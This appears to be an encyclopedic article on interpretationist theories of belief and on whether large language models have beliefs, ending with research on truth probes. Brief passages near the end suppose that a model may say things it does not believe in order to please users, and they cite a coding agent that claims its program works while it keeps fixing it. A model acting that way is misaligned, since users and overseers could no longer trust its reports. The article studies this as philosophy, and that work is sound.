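# Interpretationism about belief and whether large language models have beliefs

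## Dennett and Davidson on what it takes to have beliefs, 1971 to 1990

Interpretationism, also called interpretivism, is the view in the philosophy of mind that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways best explained by attributing them. The American philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed its two best-known forms between the early 1970s and 1990. Philosophers have since used it to ask whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have beliefs.

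In this literature, a belief is the attitude a person has when they take something to be true. Philosophers call it a propositional attitude because it is an attitude towards a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses and what "snow is white" shares with its German translation. People can have different attitudes towards the same proposition. One person may believe that it will rain, while another hopes so and a third doubts it. Most beliefs are ordinary, and people think about few of them at any given moment. Beliefs matter because, together with desires, they guide action. Someone who believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella.

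According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the core of representationalism, the view that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. In Jerry Fodor's version, the state is a sentence in a "language of thought" that the brain stores and uses in inference. Dispositionalists instead hold that to believe something is to be disposed to do certain things, such as assent when asked or show surprise on finding things otherwise. Roderick Chisholm pointed out a problem with this view in 1957, which is that no belief has a behaviour all of its own. For example, a person who believes that it will rain but enjoys getting wet leaves the umbrella at home. Interpretationists also look to behaviour, but they attribute beliefs and desires together and judge the whole set by how well it makes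 sense of what the person does.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict the next piece of text. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A program draws one of these, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result, repeating this to build an answer. To make a chatbot, developers train the network further on example dialogues and reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Software then gives it each conversation as a transcript that ends where the assistant's next turn should begin. Interpretationists ask whether attributing beliefs to such a system best explains what it does, a question that on its face leaves consciousness aside.

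### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett first defended his position in 1971, and in *True Believers* (1981) he sets out three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the predictor uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the predictor ignores the physical make-up and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though this method fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. In the intentional stance, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

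Predicting behavior from Dennett's intentional stance takes four steps. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, works out in the same way what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, a chess computer might be able to capture its opponent's knight. It ought to know where the pieces stand and which replies the rules allow, including a line of play in which the capture loses it a rook. It ought to want to win, and so to keep the rook. The predictor therefore expects it not to take the knight. A decent player can make this prediction in seconds without knowing anything about the computer's program or circuits. Often the stance only narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

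Dennett gives rules for working out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. The predictor credits the system with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. Few people would believe a man who watched someone load a gun and then said he didn't know it was loaded. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a drinker who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The predictor also credits people with basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and with desires for whatever they believe will serve these. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the case requires.

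Dennett tests whether the intentional stance works on everything by applying it to the lectern in his lecture hall. He supposes that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay put, and it does. But the exercise adds no predictive power, since everybody already knew what the lectern would do, and Dennett tailored its beliefs to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance gives predictions that no other practicable method could.

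The word "practicable" raises a difficulty because it seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from the motions of particles, and asked whether humans would be believers to them. Dennett answers that such Martians would be missing something objective. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they might not see that indefinitely many other movements would also have ordered the shares and had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the telephone and tells her husband to bring wine when he comes home with his boss. The human, who is listening, predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people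 will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every intersection and near-collision on the way, and the human's success looks like magic to him. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed is a matter of fact. Dennett therefore considers himself both a realist and an interpretationist about belief.

His realism has limits. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the strategy yields no stable interpretation, and Dennett thinks there is then no fact about exactly what they believe. Two interpretations might even fit one person equally well, although he expects this hardly ever to matter in practice with human beings. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) returned to the question of how real beliefs are on this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs on that account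 to the equator. No stripe runs through the Congo, but someone who says that a country lies on the equator still says something true about its position.

Many readers have taken Dennett's readiness to apply the intentional stance to thermostats as a reason to reject it. He says that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, but he then takes most of this back. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. All it "believes" is that something is too much one way or the other. Dennett then imagines engineers giving it the ability to see when occupants are shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, and its states come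 to be about heat, and about this room, in a more demanding sense. For Dennett, there is no point at which the device begins to have beliefs, and a person differs from a thermostat enormously, but only in degree.

Dennett also uses the thermostat series to answer the representationalists. He agrees that behaviour as versatile as a person's severely limits what can be going on inside, and he expects some loose version of the language of thought to turn out correct. But he treats this as a hypothesis about machinery. One can accept the empirical claim that people's behaviour shows the pattern and still doubt the separate empirical claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces it.

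### Davidson's radical interpreter

Davidson approached belief through language. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language and has to work out both what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes. He called this radical interpretation. Suppose the speaker utters the same short sentence whenever rain begins. The sentence may well mean that it is raining, if that is what the speaker believes. It could also mean that the sun is out, if the speaker mistakenly believes that instead. An interpreter who knew either the beliefs or the meanings could work out the other, but the radical interpreter starts with neither.

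The principle of charity breaks the circle by requiring an interpreter to take the speaker to be largely right and consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into two principles. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter looks for a fair degree of logic in what the speaker thinks. Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world that the interpreter would. The interpreter needs both principles because, if the speaker could believe anything at all, no behaviour would favour one interpretation over another. For Davidson, a being with beliefs is one that an interpreter could in principle understand in this way.

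Davidson combines charity with the claim that beliefs come only in large and mostly coherent sets. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he argues for this claim using a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves up a maple at the last moment, and the dog stands barking under the oak. Malcolm thought it obvious that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could hold one belief without the other, but he finds it hard to make sense of the question for the dog. He also asks whether the dog can believe an object is a tree without believing that trees grow, need water and can burn. He holds that no particular belief of this kind is required, but that without many of them there is no reason to call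 the dog's belief one about a tree. He adds that each belief gets its identity from its logical relations to others, so radical incoherence is impossible. People are often irrational, but only against a background of mostly coherent beliefs.

Dennett could agree with nearly all of this so far. He and Davidson disagree about what predictive success proves. Davidson grants that people explain and predict what dogs and frogs do by attributing beliefs to them, and that nobody has a better general method, but he denies that this shows the animals have beliefs. In his example, an observer who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way of explaining a missile's movements than to suppose that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer would be justified but wrong, because the better explanation is that the people who designed the missile had the desire and beliefs the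 observer attributes to it.

Davidson's stricter condition is that a believer must have the concept of belief. He argues for this with an example about surprise. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket will be surprised if he empties it and finds none. To be surprised, and not merely startled, he must notice a contrast between what he believed and what he has now found, and so have a belief about a belief. Davidson claims that no creature could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to this kind of surprise. He then argues that the concept of belief involves the idea of an objective truth that one may get wrong, and that creatures acquire this idea only by communicating about a world they share. He compares this to triangulation. An observer fixed in one spot cannot tell how far away things are, but two speakers who respond to the same object and to each other provide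 the base line needed to locate it.

Neither step is secure. Davidson admits that he does not know how to show that communication is the only route to the idea of objective truth, the claim behind the second step, and he offers the triangulation analogy in place of a proof. The first step assumes that a surprised creature must think of its earlier belief as false. An animal that stops, searches and changes course when things go wrong has in some sense registered a mistake, but Davidson needs more argument to show that it must also have this thought. The philosopher Adina Roskies raises the related objection that, even if believers must interpret one another, it is unclear why they need so robust a concept of belief to do it. The weaker claim that a single belief needs many others survives these objections and is more plausible.

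### Davidson on machines

Davidson applied these ideas to computers in two essays of 1990, which appear in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). "Turing's Test" discusses Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson simplifies the game so that the judge faces a single object and has to decide whether it is thinking. If its answers are in good English and show knowledge of the world, thought must be responsible for them, but that thought may be the programmer's. A programmer who understood English and connected its words with things could have given the object only connections between words. Typed messages alone cannot rule this out. The judge needs to see the object dealing with things that both of them can perceive, and to see how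 its words depend on those things. Davidson therefore objects that Turing allowed the judge too little outward evidence, not that he relied on such evidence.

For Davidson, thought requires past interaction with the world as well as a shared world in the present. A computer with sensors could be built to produce the sentence "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. A person who does this learned it from dogs. If the manufacturer installed the response and the computer has never encountered a dog, Davidson sees no reason to think that it means anything by the word. The companion essay, "Representation and Interpretation", gives a more extreme case. If lightning struck a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produced a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson, the copy would greet his friends in what sounded like English, but it would have no thoughts, because it would have no past dealings with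 anything to think about. Davidson does not think materials matter in principle. He writes that he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers if he learned that Dennett was made of silicon chips. In his view, an artefact could think if it had learned from the world and a human interpreter could come to understand it.

In the same essay, Davidson regards talk of computers playing chess as metaphorical. To want to win at chess, a player must know what winning is in general, which takes some grasp of rules and games, and must have other desires that can compete with this one. Similarly, a computer that prints the departure time of a flight from Turin to London does not know when the flight leaves, because it does not know what a flight is or where Turin is. Engineers could in principle add what is missing, but Davidson would attribute no beliefs to the system until it had much of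 the basic information that people have, whereas Dennett would attribute a few thin ones before then.

The historical condition is harder to reconcile with the rest of Davidson's view. Anyone who did not know where the swamp creature came from would find it exactly as easy to interpret as Davidson himself. If it still has no beliefs, then having beliefs requires more than being interpretable from present behaviour, however much of that behaviour the interpreter sees. Davidson accepts this consequence, but an interpretationist like Dennett has no obvious reason to.

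### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that the right behaviour is not enough for intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. He describes a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour, whatever the judge types. Its programmers consider every string of sentences that people could type in that time, a finite number because English has finitely many words, and store all those in which one party's contributions make sense. For consistency, they might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth from one of them, and so on until the hour ends.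 Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". Credit for its wit belongs to the programmers, just as credit for brilliant chess belongs to the two grandmasters when a player faces both at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

Block's stated target is behaviourism, but the example is also a problem for Dennett. Anyone talking to the machine could predict its replies from the intentional stance as well as they could predict Aunt Bertha's, so by Dennett's formula it is a believer. Block allows that Martians with very different mental machinery from ours could be fully intelligent. His argument requires only that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence.

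One reply is that nobody could build Block's table. Block himself calculates how large it would be. Starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, he supposes that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's talk takes a hundred. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Dennett does not discuss Block in *True Believers*, but his argument there supports this reply. He observes that small increases in what a system must handle multiply its internal complexity, and concludes that brains must use compact general principles. In the actual world, then, anything that converses well for long has much more inside it than a list. This holds for LLMs too, because a network with a trillion adjustable numbers could not store Block's table and must produce its replies in some other way.

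Block answers that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That answer has force against Dennett, whose thesis is that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer. A counterexample to that thesis counts even if it could never be built. But the arithmetic showing that the machine could not be built does protect the everyday inference from rich behaviour to belief.

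Another way out is to change the definition to require sensible responses without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the new requirement concerns internal processing. He adds that a computer could meet the requirement by simulating every particle in a person's body, and that such a computer would not be intelligent either. This second verdict is much less compelling than the first. The simulation would reproduce in some form everything that happens in the person's brain, so an interpretationist can say that it thinks.

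Davidson's conditions offer a more principled defence, although he doesn't discuss Block's example in either of his 1990 essays. The typing machine does not interact with dogs or trees, and the best explanation of its remarks is what its programmers believed, as with the missile. Block notes that it is logically possible for the strings to have come into existence by accident, without programmers. Davidson can set that case aside along with the creature from the swamp. But Block also extends the design to a robot that stores a response to every possible sequence of sensory inputs. Such a robot would move about among real dogs, and what it did today would depend on what it had met yesterday. After some years it would outwardly appear to have exactly the sort of history Davidson requires. To deny that it had learned anything, he would have to point out that every response was in the table from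 the start, which is a fact about the inside of the machine.

Block's argument therefore refutes the claim that behaviour alone, whatever produces it, is enough for belief. Interpretationists can repair their view by adding a clause that excludes the mere retrieval of stored answers. This small change keeps the rest of the view intact and leaves open almost every other question about how a believer works inside.

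## Interpretationism applied to language models, 2022 to 2026

No LLM could store Block's lookup table, so interpretationists can judge LLMs as Dennett judged chess computers, by asking how well beliefs and desires explain the models' behavior. This question became pressing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Shanahan's shorthand

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, accepts the intentional stance towards LLMs as a convenient shorthand, like saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. Such talk about a watch does no harm because nobody takes it literally, but Shanahan warns that people can easily forget it is shorthand when they talk about LLMs. For example, a model does better on reasoning tasks when the user tells it to think step by step, which makes it very tempting to see the model as human-like. Dennett, by contrast, holds that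 a system really does have beliefs if the stance reliably predicts its behaviour.

Shanahan explains his doubts with an example in which Alice asks her friend Bob, and then a simple chatbot called BOT, which country lies to the south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Shanahan distinguishes the bare model inside BOT from the chatbot as a whole. The bare model only predicts words, and knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing a fact about the world. The whole chatbot is at least the right kind of thing to have beliefs, but BOT cannot check its words against the world or against what other speakers say. Shanahan holds that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence from the world.

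Interpretationists have little reason to accept the argument about the bare model. Dennett's Martians could describe everything a stockbroker does as the motion of particles, and the stockbroker would still have beliefs. Similarly, a chatbot may be a next-word predictor and also have beliefs. The demand for evidence is harder to dismiss, and it resembles Davidson's requirement that a thinker deal with things in a shared world. But Shanahan recognises that systems can meet this demand to different degrees, and he finds the intentional stance more compelling for a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and corrects itself. He also discusses SayCan, a robot in which an LLM suggests actions and a separate module uses the robot's sensors to work out which are possible. He remains cautious even here, partly because the LLM learned language from text alone and not by doing things with other speakers.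 An interpretationist of Dennett's kind can reject this objection because it concerns the system's history, just as they can reject the same objection to Davidson's swamp creature.

### Frankish's chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applies Dennett's theory directly to LLMs, partly to give them the benefit of the doubt. Nobody could predict a chatbot's replies by tracing electrical signals through the hardware. Knowing what its developers designed it to do lets one predict that it will give a suitable reply, but not what the reply will be. Someone using a chatbot in a language they couldn't read would be in this position. To predict more, they would have to treat the chatbot as understanding the question and having beliefs about the answer.

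In an informal test, Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Honoré de Balzac, and it told him that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and where the bride was. He also asked where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to visit the town where her favourite author married. All the answers were consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv. Anyone who credited the chatbot with that belief, and with some grasp of what a wedding is, could have predicted the gist of each answer, though not the wording. Frankish thinks that attributing millions of other beliefs to it would be equally useful for predicting its replies to other questions. He admits that in another trial the chatbot placed the wedding in Paris, and that LLMs sometimes give incoherent replies that no interpretation fits.

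Beliefs lead to action only in combination with desires, so Frankish also has to explain why a chatbot replies at all. He argues that it has no desire to inform or advise anyone. People want to communicate because they have needs that they can meet only by cooperating, whereas an LLM does not have to keep itself alive or reproduce. He compares it to a chess computer, which does not play for the thrill of competition and is most simply interpreted as just wanting to play chess. Frankish suggests that a chatbot similarly wants to play the "chat game", in which the player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards. The replies should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, which are the standards of cooperation set out by the philosopher Paul Grice. The user can change the rules for one session, for instance by asking for fiction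 or verse. Frankish concludes that LLMs are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one goal.

Frankish answers the objection that, by this reasoning, people might seem to be playing the chat game too. He says that what people say is bound up with everything else they do, and that explaining the whole takes many more desires. This answer limits his conclusion to systems that only talk. If a software agent edits files, runs tests and tries again when they fail, a desire to chat does not explain what it does. His claim about needs is doubtful even for chatbots. Dennett works out what a system ought to want partly from its purpose, and a company that builds a chatbot to help people has given it one. An interpreter would predict nearly the same replies from a desire to help as from a desire to make cooperative moves in a game, so conversation alone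 gives little basis for choosing between them.

A similar difficulty arises for the chatbot's beliefs. An interpreter might say that the chatbot has no belief about Balzac, only a belief that a certain sentence about Balzac is a good one to produce. Frankish suspects that this interpretation predicts the same replies as one that attributes beliefs about Balzac, and that for an interpretationist the two therefore say the same thing. Davidson would disagree, because he thought typed messages could not show whether a machine connects its words with things or only with other words.

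### Lederman and Mahowald on new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that an LLM is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this into a view they call bibliotechnism, on which LLMs are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If so, anything LLMs write can have only derivative meaning, inherited from text that people wrote. Photocopies have this kind of meaning. If a photocopier accidentally copied a page of a Shakespeare biography, the name on the copy would still refer to Shakespeare, because it was copied from a name the biographer used to refer to him.

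But LLMs also write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can explain how these have meaning. They start with a program that picks single words at random from its data. If it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would inherit its meaning, but the sentence as a whole would be an accident, like sand blown into the shape of writing. Another program takes a sentence and replaces the name in it. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. What LLMs produce also depends on their data. They produce intelligible text because they learn from intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this dependence is enough for LLMs' new sentences to inherit meaning.

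New names are a harder problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model made the name up, nobody in the training data had used it for him, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from earlier text. In a second example, an LLM draws a new picture with keyboard characters and names the parts. No earlier text could refer to those parts, because they did not exist until the LLM drew them.

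A bibliotechnist could reply that the name gets its reference from some other human intention, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **The people who rate answers during training.** Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could use new names well enough too.
- **The model's creators.** The maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has ever thought about. But suppose that one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names.
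- **The user who wrote the prompt.** A program could produce the same prompt by chance, and the reply would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but a simple version would also give meaning to the wind's writing in the sand. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever avoid this by asking what a reader could come to know from the text. Their account, however, would seem to give linguistic meaning to the croak of a frog that sounded like "rain" and reliably came before wet weather.

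On a standard theory from Saul Kripke, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. If GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, this theory covers the case unchanged. Interpretationists can say that GPT-4 had this intention if beliefs, desires and intentions explain its behaviour well. According to Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation should make accurate predictions that are easy to derive and cover a wide range of circumstances. The interpreter must also be able to specify those circumstances independently. The theory that an apple falls because it wants to fall fails this requirement, since nobody can say when the apple wants to fall except by watching it.

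They apply the criteria to an example in which a user tells an LLM that Lu is a professor of French history and asks it to list features of Lu. It might answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation would appeal to the training data and the numbers in the network, but it would be hard to use to predict the answer. Supposing that the LLM believes Lu is a professor of French history makes prediction much easier. Attributing beliefs can be useful even when the model makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Some inconsistency is also compatible with having beliefs, just as people's speech errors do not show that they have none. But if a model gave radically inconsistent answers about everything, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

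Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions. They find the theory attractive but do not try to prove it. They also stress that, on this theory, having such attitudes depends on whether enough of a system's behaviour fits the pattern, and requires neither consciousness nor intelligence. On many philosophical views, spiders and fish have beliefs despite their limited intelligence. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that LLMs are conscious.

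The argument from new names depends on the judgement that those names mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the opposite direction. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, that LLMs cannot plausibly have those intentions, and that their output is therefore meaningless. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, instead traces the meaning of an LLM's output to the intentions behind its design, a view similar to the second reply above. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for a compromise on which most LLM text is meaningful but the new names are not. Whether or not the name refers to Robespierre, a reader can work out that the clues fit him, as in solving a riddle. The case of Lu is better evidence for interpretationists because it depends on predictions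 that anyone can check.

Lederman and Mahowald's criteria do not rule out beliefs in Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a huge table. They say that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, has no beliefs because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it does. But nobody could make predictions by consulting a table as large as Block's, so interpretationists still need the separate clause that denies beliefs to systems that only look up stored answers.

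### Goldstein and Levinstein on action

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a more cautious conclusion in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). In the version published in 2026, they stress that interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires only together. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. An LLM could therefore represent the world in detail and still have no beliefs, if its behaviour were too disorganised to serve any goal.

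One worry is that producing text is too limited a form of action to support attributing beliefs to LLMs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some LLMs, such as Google's PaLM-E, control robots and can pick up a bag of potato chips when asked. They add that much human action now takes place in text, and that a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. This second reply is more important because it applies to ordinary chatbots.

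As evidence that LLMs can plan in text, Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which Mei and colleagues (2024) had chatbots play games of social cooperation. In the Ultimatum Game, one player, the proposer, offers a way to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The older of two ChatGPT models tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. The newer one, based on GPT-4, did not change its offers, but it asked for a smaller share as responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that LLMs can use game theory to deal with other agents. A chatbot may change its offer because it has learned how the game looks from the other side, but the earlier round is also text in its conversation, so the change might show only that LLMs' behavior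 depends heavily on what they have just read.

Coding agents provide better evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how these systems break a large task into smaller ones, write and debug code across many files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes certain things about the code, wants to meet the user's specification and intends to carry out its current plan. It often writes the plan down and then follows it. Unlike Shanahan's BOT, it also gets evidence from outside the conversation and can correct its assumptions about the code when a test fails.

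Goldstein and Levinstein raise three complications about agents. The first is that users set an agent's goals, so any desires an interpreter attributes to the agent derive from its instructions. This should not trouble Dennett, who attributes a desire to win to a chess computer that did not choose its game. Employees also pursue goals set by others. Interpretationists care about whether a goal explains the agent's behavior, regardless of who set it.

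Their second complication is that current agents start every session with no memory of earlier ones, so they never form lasting beliefs. This claim is too general to cover all LLM products. Frankish mentions Replika, a chatbot that collects information about its users and adjusts its replies to it, and he allows that this might justify crediting it with beliefs about them. A coding agent with access to files could also leave notes for a later session. Even an agent that forgets everything at the end of a session could have beliefs during it. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point when they discuss the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that believers must be able to change their beliefs in response to strong evidence. The numbers in an LLM's network stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn from examples and corrections within a conversation. They add that people,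 too, often forget what they believed.

The third complication is more serious, because an agent's apparent goals may be competing tendencies with no coherent set of desires behind them. Goldstein and Levinstein draw on the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that the training meant to make chatbots behave well produces only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. An agent's behaviour reflects its original training on text, its later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them.

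### Instability

Shanahan and others have observed that slightly rewording a question can make an LLM behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the LLM as pursuing one goal by various means. Goldstein and Levinstein call this "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires, and suggest two replies that they think deserve further work.

One reply, which Frankish also mentions as a possibility, is that each conversation produces a separate agent. If a user asks for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Monday's agent wants to write a poem and Tuesday's wants to win at chess. Each does a difficult task well, and the best explanation may be that it has the beliefs and desires the task requires. This accounts well for differences between tasks, but not for an LLM that contradicts itself within one conversation. It is also unconvincing when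 two people ask the same factual question in slightly different words and get opposite answers. An interpreter could say that they spoke to two agents with opposite beliefs, but could not know in advance which agent a given wording would produce. Attributing the beliefs would therefore add no predictive power, as with Dennett's lectern.

The other reply is that the LLM has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it does not always say what it believes. Varying answers would then be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. Researchers can test this reply. An LLM that wants to please should change its answer when the user's preferences seem to change, but not when someone rewords the question in a way that has no bearing on those preferences. If such rewording does change the answer, the goal of pleasing the user does not explain why. The reply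 also creates a problem for interpretationists. If an LLM's statements are often insincere, they are poor evidence of what it believes, and an interpreter needs to see it do something that depends on the belief. For example, a coding agent that says a program works but keeps trying to repair it gives the interpreter a reason to doubt what it said.

Neither reply fully solves the problem, but instability need not rule out belief altogether. As Lederman and Mahowald argue, it depends on how common and how deep the inconsistency is. An LLM might be stable enough to have beliefs about geography, for example, even if its answers about its own preferences change with every prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein propose testing whether an LLM's plans persist by measuring how its strategies in games change under different prompts.

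They conclude that LLMs have robust internal representations, but leave open whether LLMs have beliefs and desires in the full sense. They find the behaviour of LLMs in games suggestive and the behaviour of coding agents hard to dismiss, but neither decisive. They think representationalists will find the question easier to settle than interpretationists will, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside an LLM. Levinstein has worked with Daniel Herrmann on criteria for recognising a belief there. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, argue instead that researchers should study a model's behaviour first, because the methods for finding beliefs inside it are too fragile.

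## Looking for beliefs inside the model, 2023 to 2026

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain why someone might study an LLM's internal workings to find out what it believes. People's actions are a good guide to their beliefs. Someone who keeps investing in the American stock market evidently expects it to rise, even if they never say so. But an LLM only produces text, and its reports about its own beliefs are unreliable because it may give whatever answer suits its training. Clever prompting doesn't solve the problem, since everything in the prompt can influence the answer.

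Economists have ways of getting people to reveal their beliefs honestly, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that these fail with LLMs. One method is to pay people for forecasts using the Brier score. A person who announces probability x for an event receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Suppose someone's credence, or degree of belief, that it will rain is 0.7. They can expect to earn 79 cents if they announce 0.7, which is more than any other announcement would earn, and only 70 cents if they claim to be certain. But nobody can pay an LLM, and money might not motivate it anyway. Unlike with a person's brain, however, researchers can read every number an LLM computes, change any of them, and run the model again from exactly the same starting point.

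Levinstein and Herrmann also reject Shanahan's argument that the bare model has no beliefs because it only predicts words. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to earn it. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may help an LLM predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann think whether LLMs do this is largely an empirical question.

### Reading truth from a model's activations

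An LLM processes a sentence in stages called layers, each of which computes thousands of temporary numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train to read information from these numbers. To build a truth probe, they feed the LLM sentences they know to be true or false, record its activations at the end of each sentence, and train the probe to tell the true sentences from the false ones using the activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim they are thinking about.

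Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had built probes of this kind using about 6,000 statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check whether it had learned something about truth in general. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and got similar results. Their probes were right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts.

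Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these sentences were true, so guessing would have given about 50% accuracy, but the probes scored only 37 to 41%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored below 20%, so the probes were not simply ignoring it, but they were not detecting truth either. Levinstein and Herrmann next trained new probes on both the original scientific facts and negated sentences about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%. The probes had probably learned some other feature that went together with truth in the training sentences. Similarly, a program that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand may label a cow on sand as a camel.

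Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method from Collin Burns and colleagues that does not need sentences labeled true or false. Training rewards the probe for giving a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far apart, as they should if the model firmly believes one and disbelieves the other. The probes met these conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%. Most had learned to tell which sentence contained the negation. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and those with one about 0.04, whether or not they were true.

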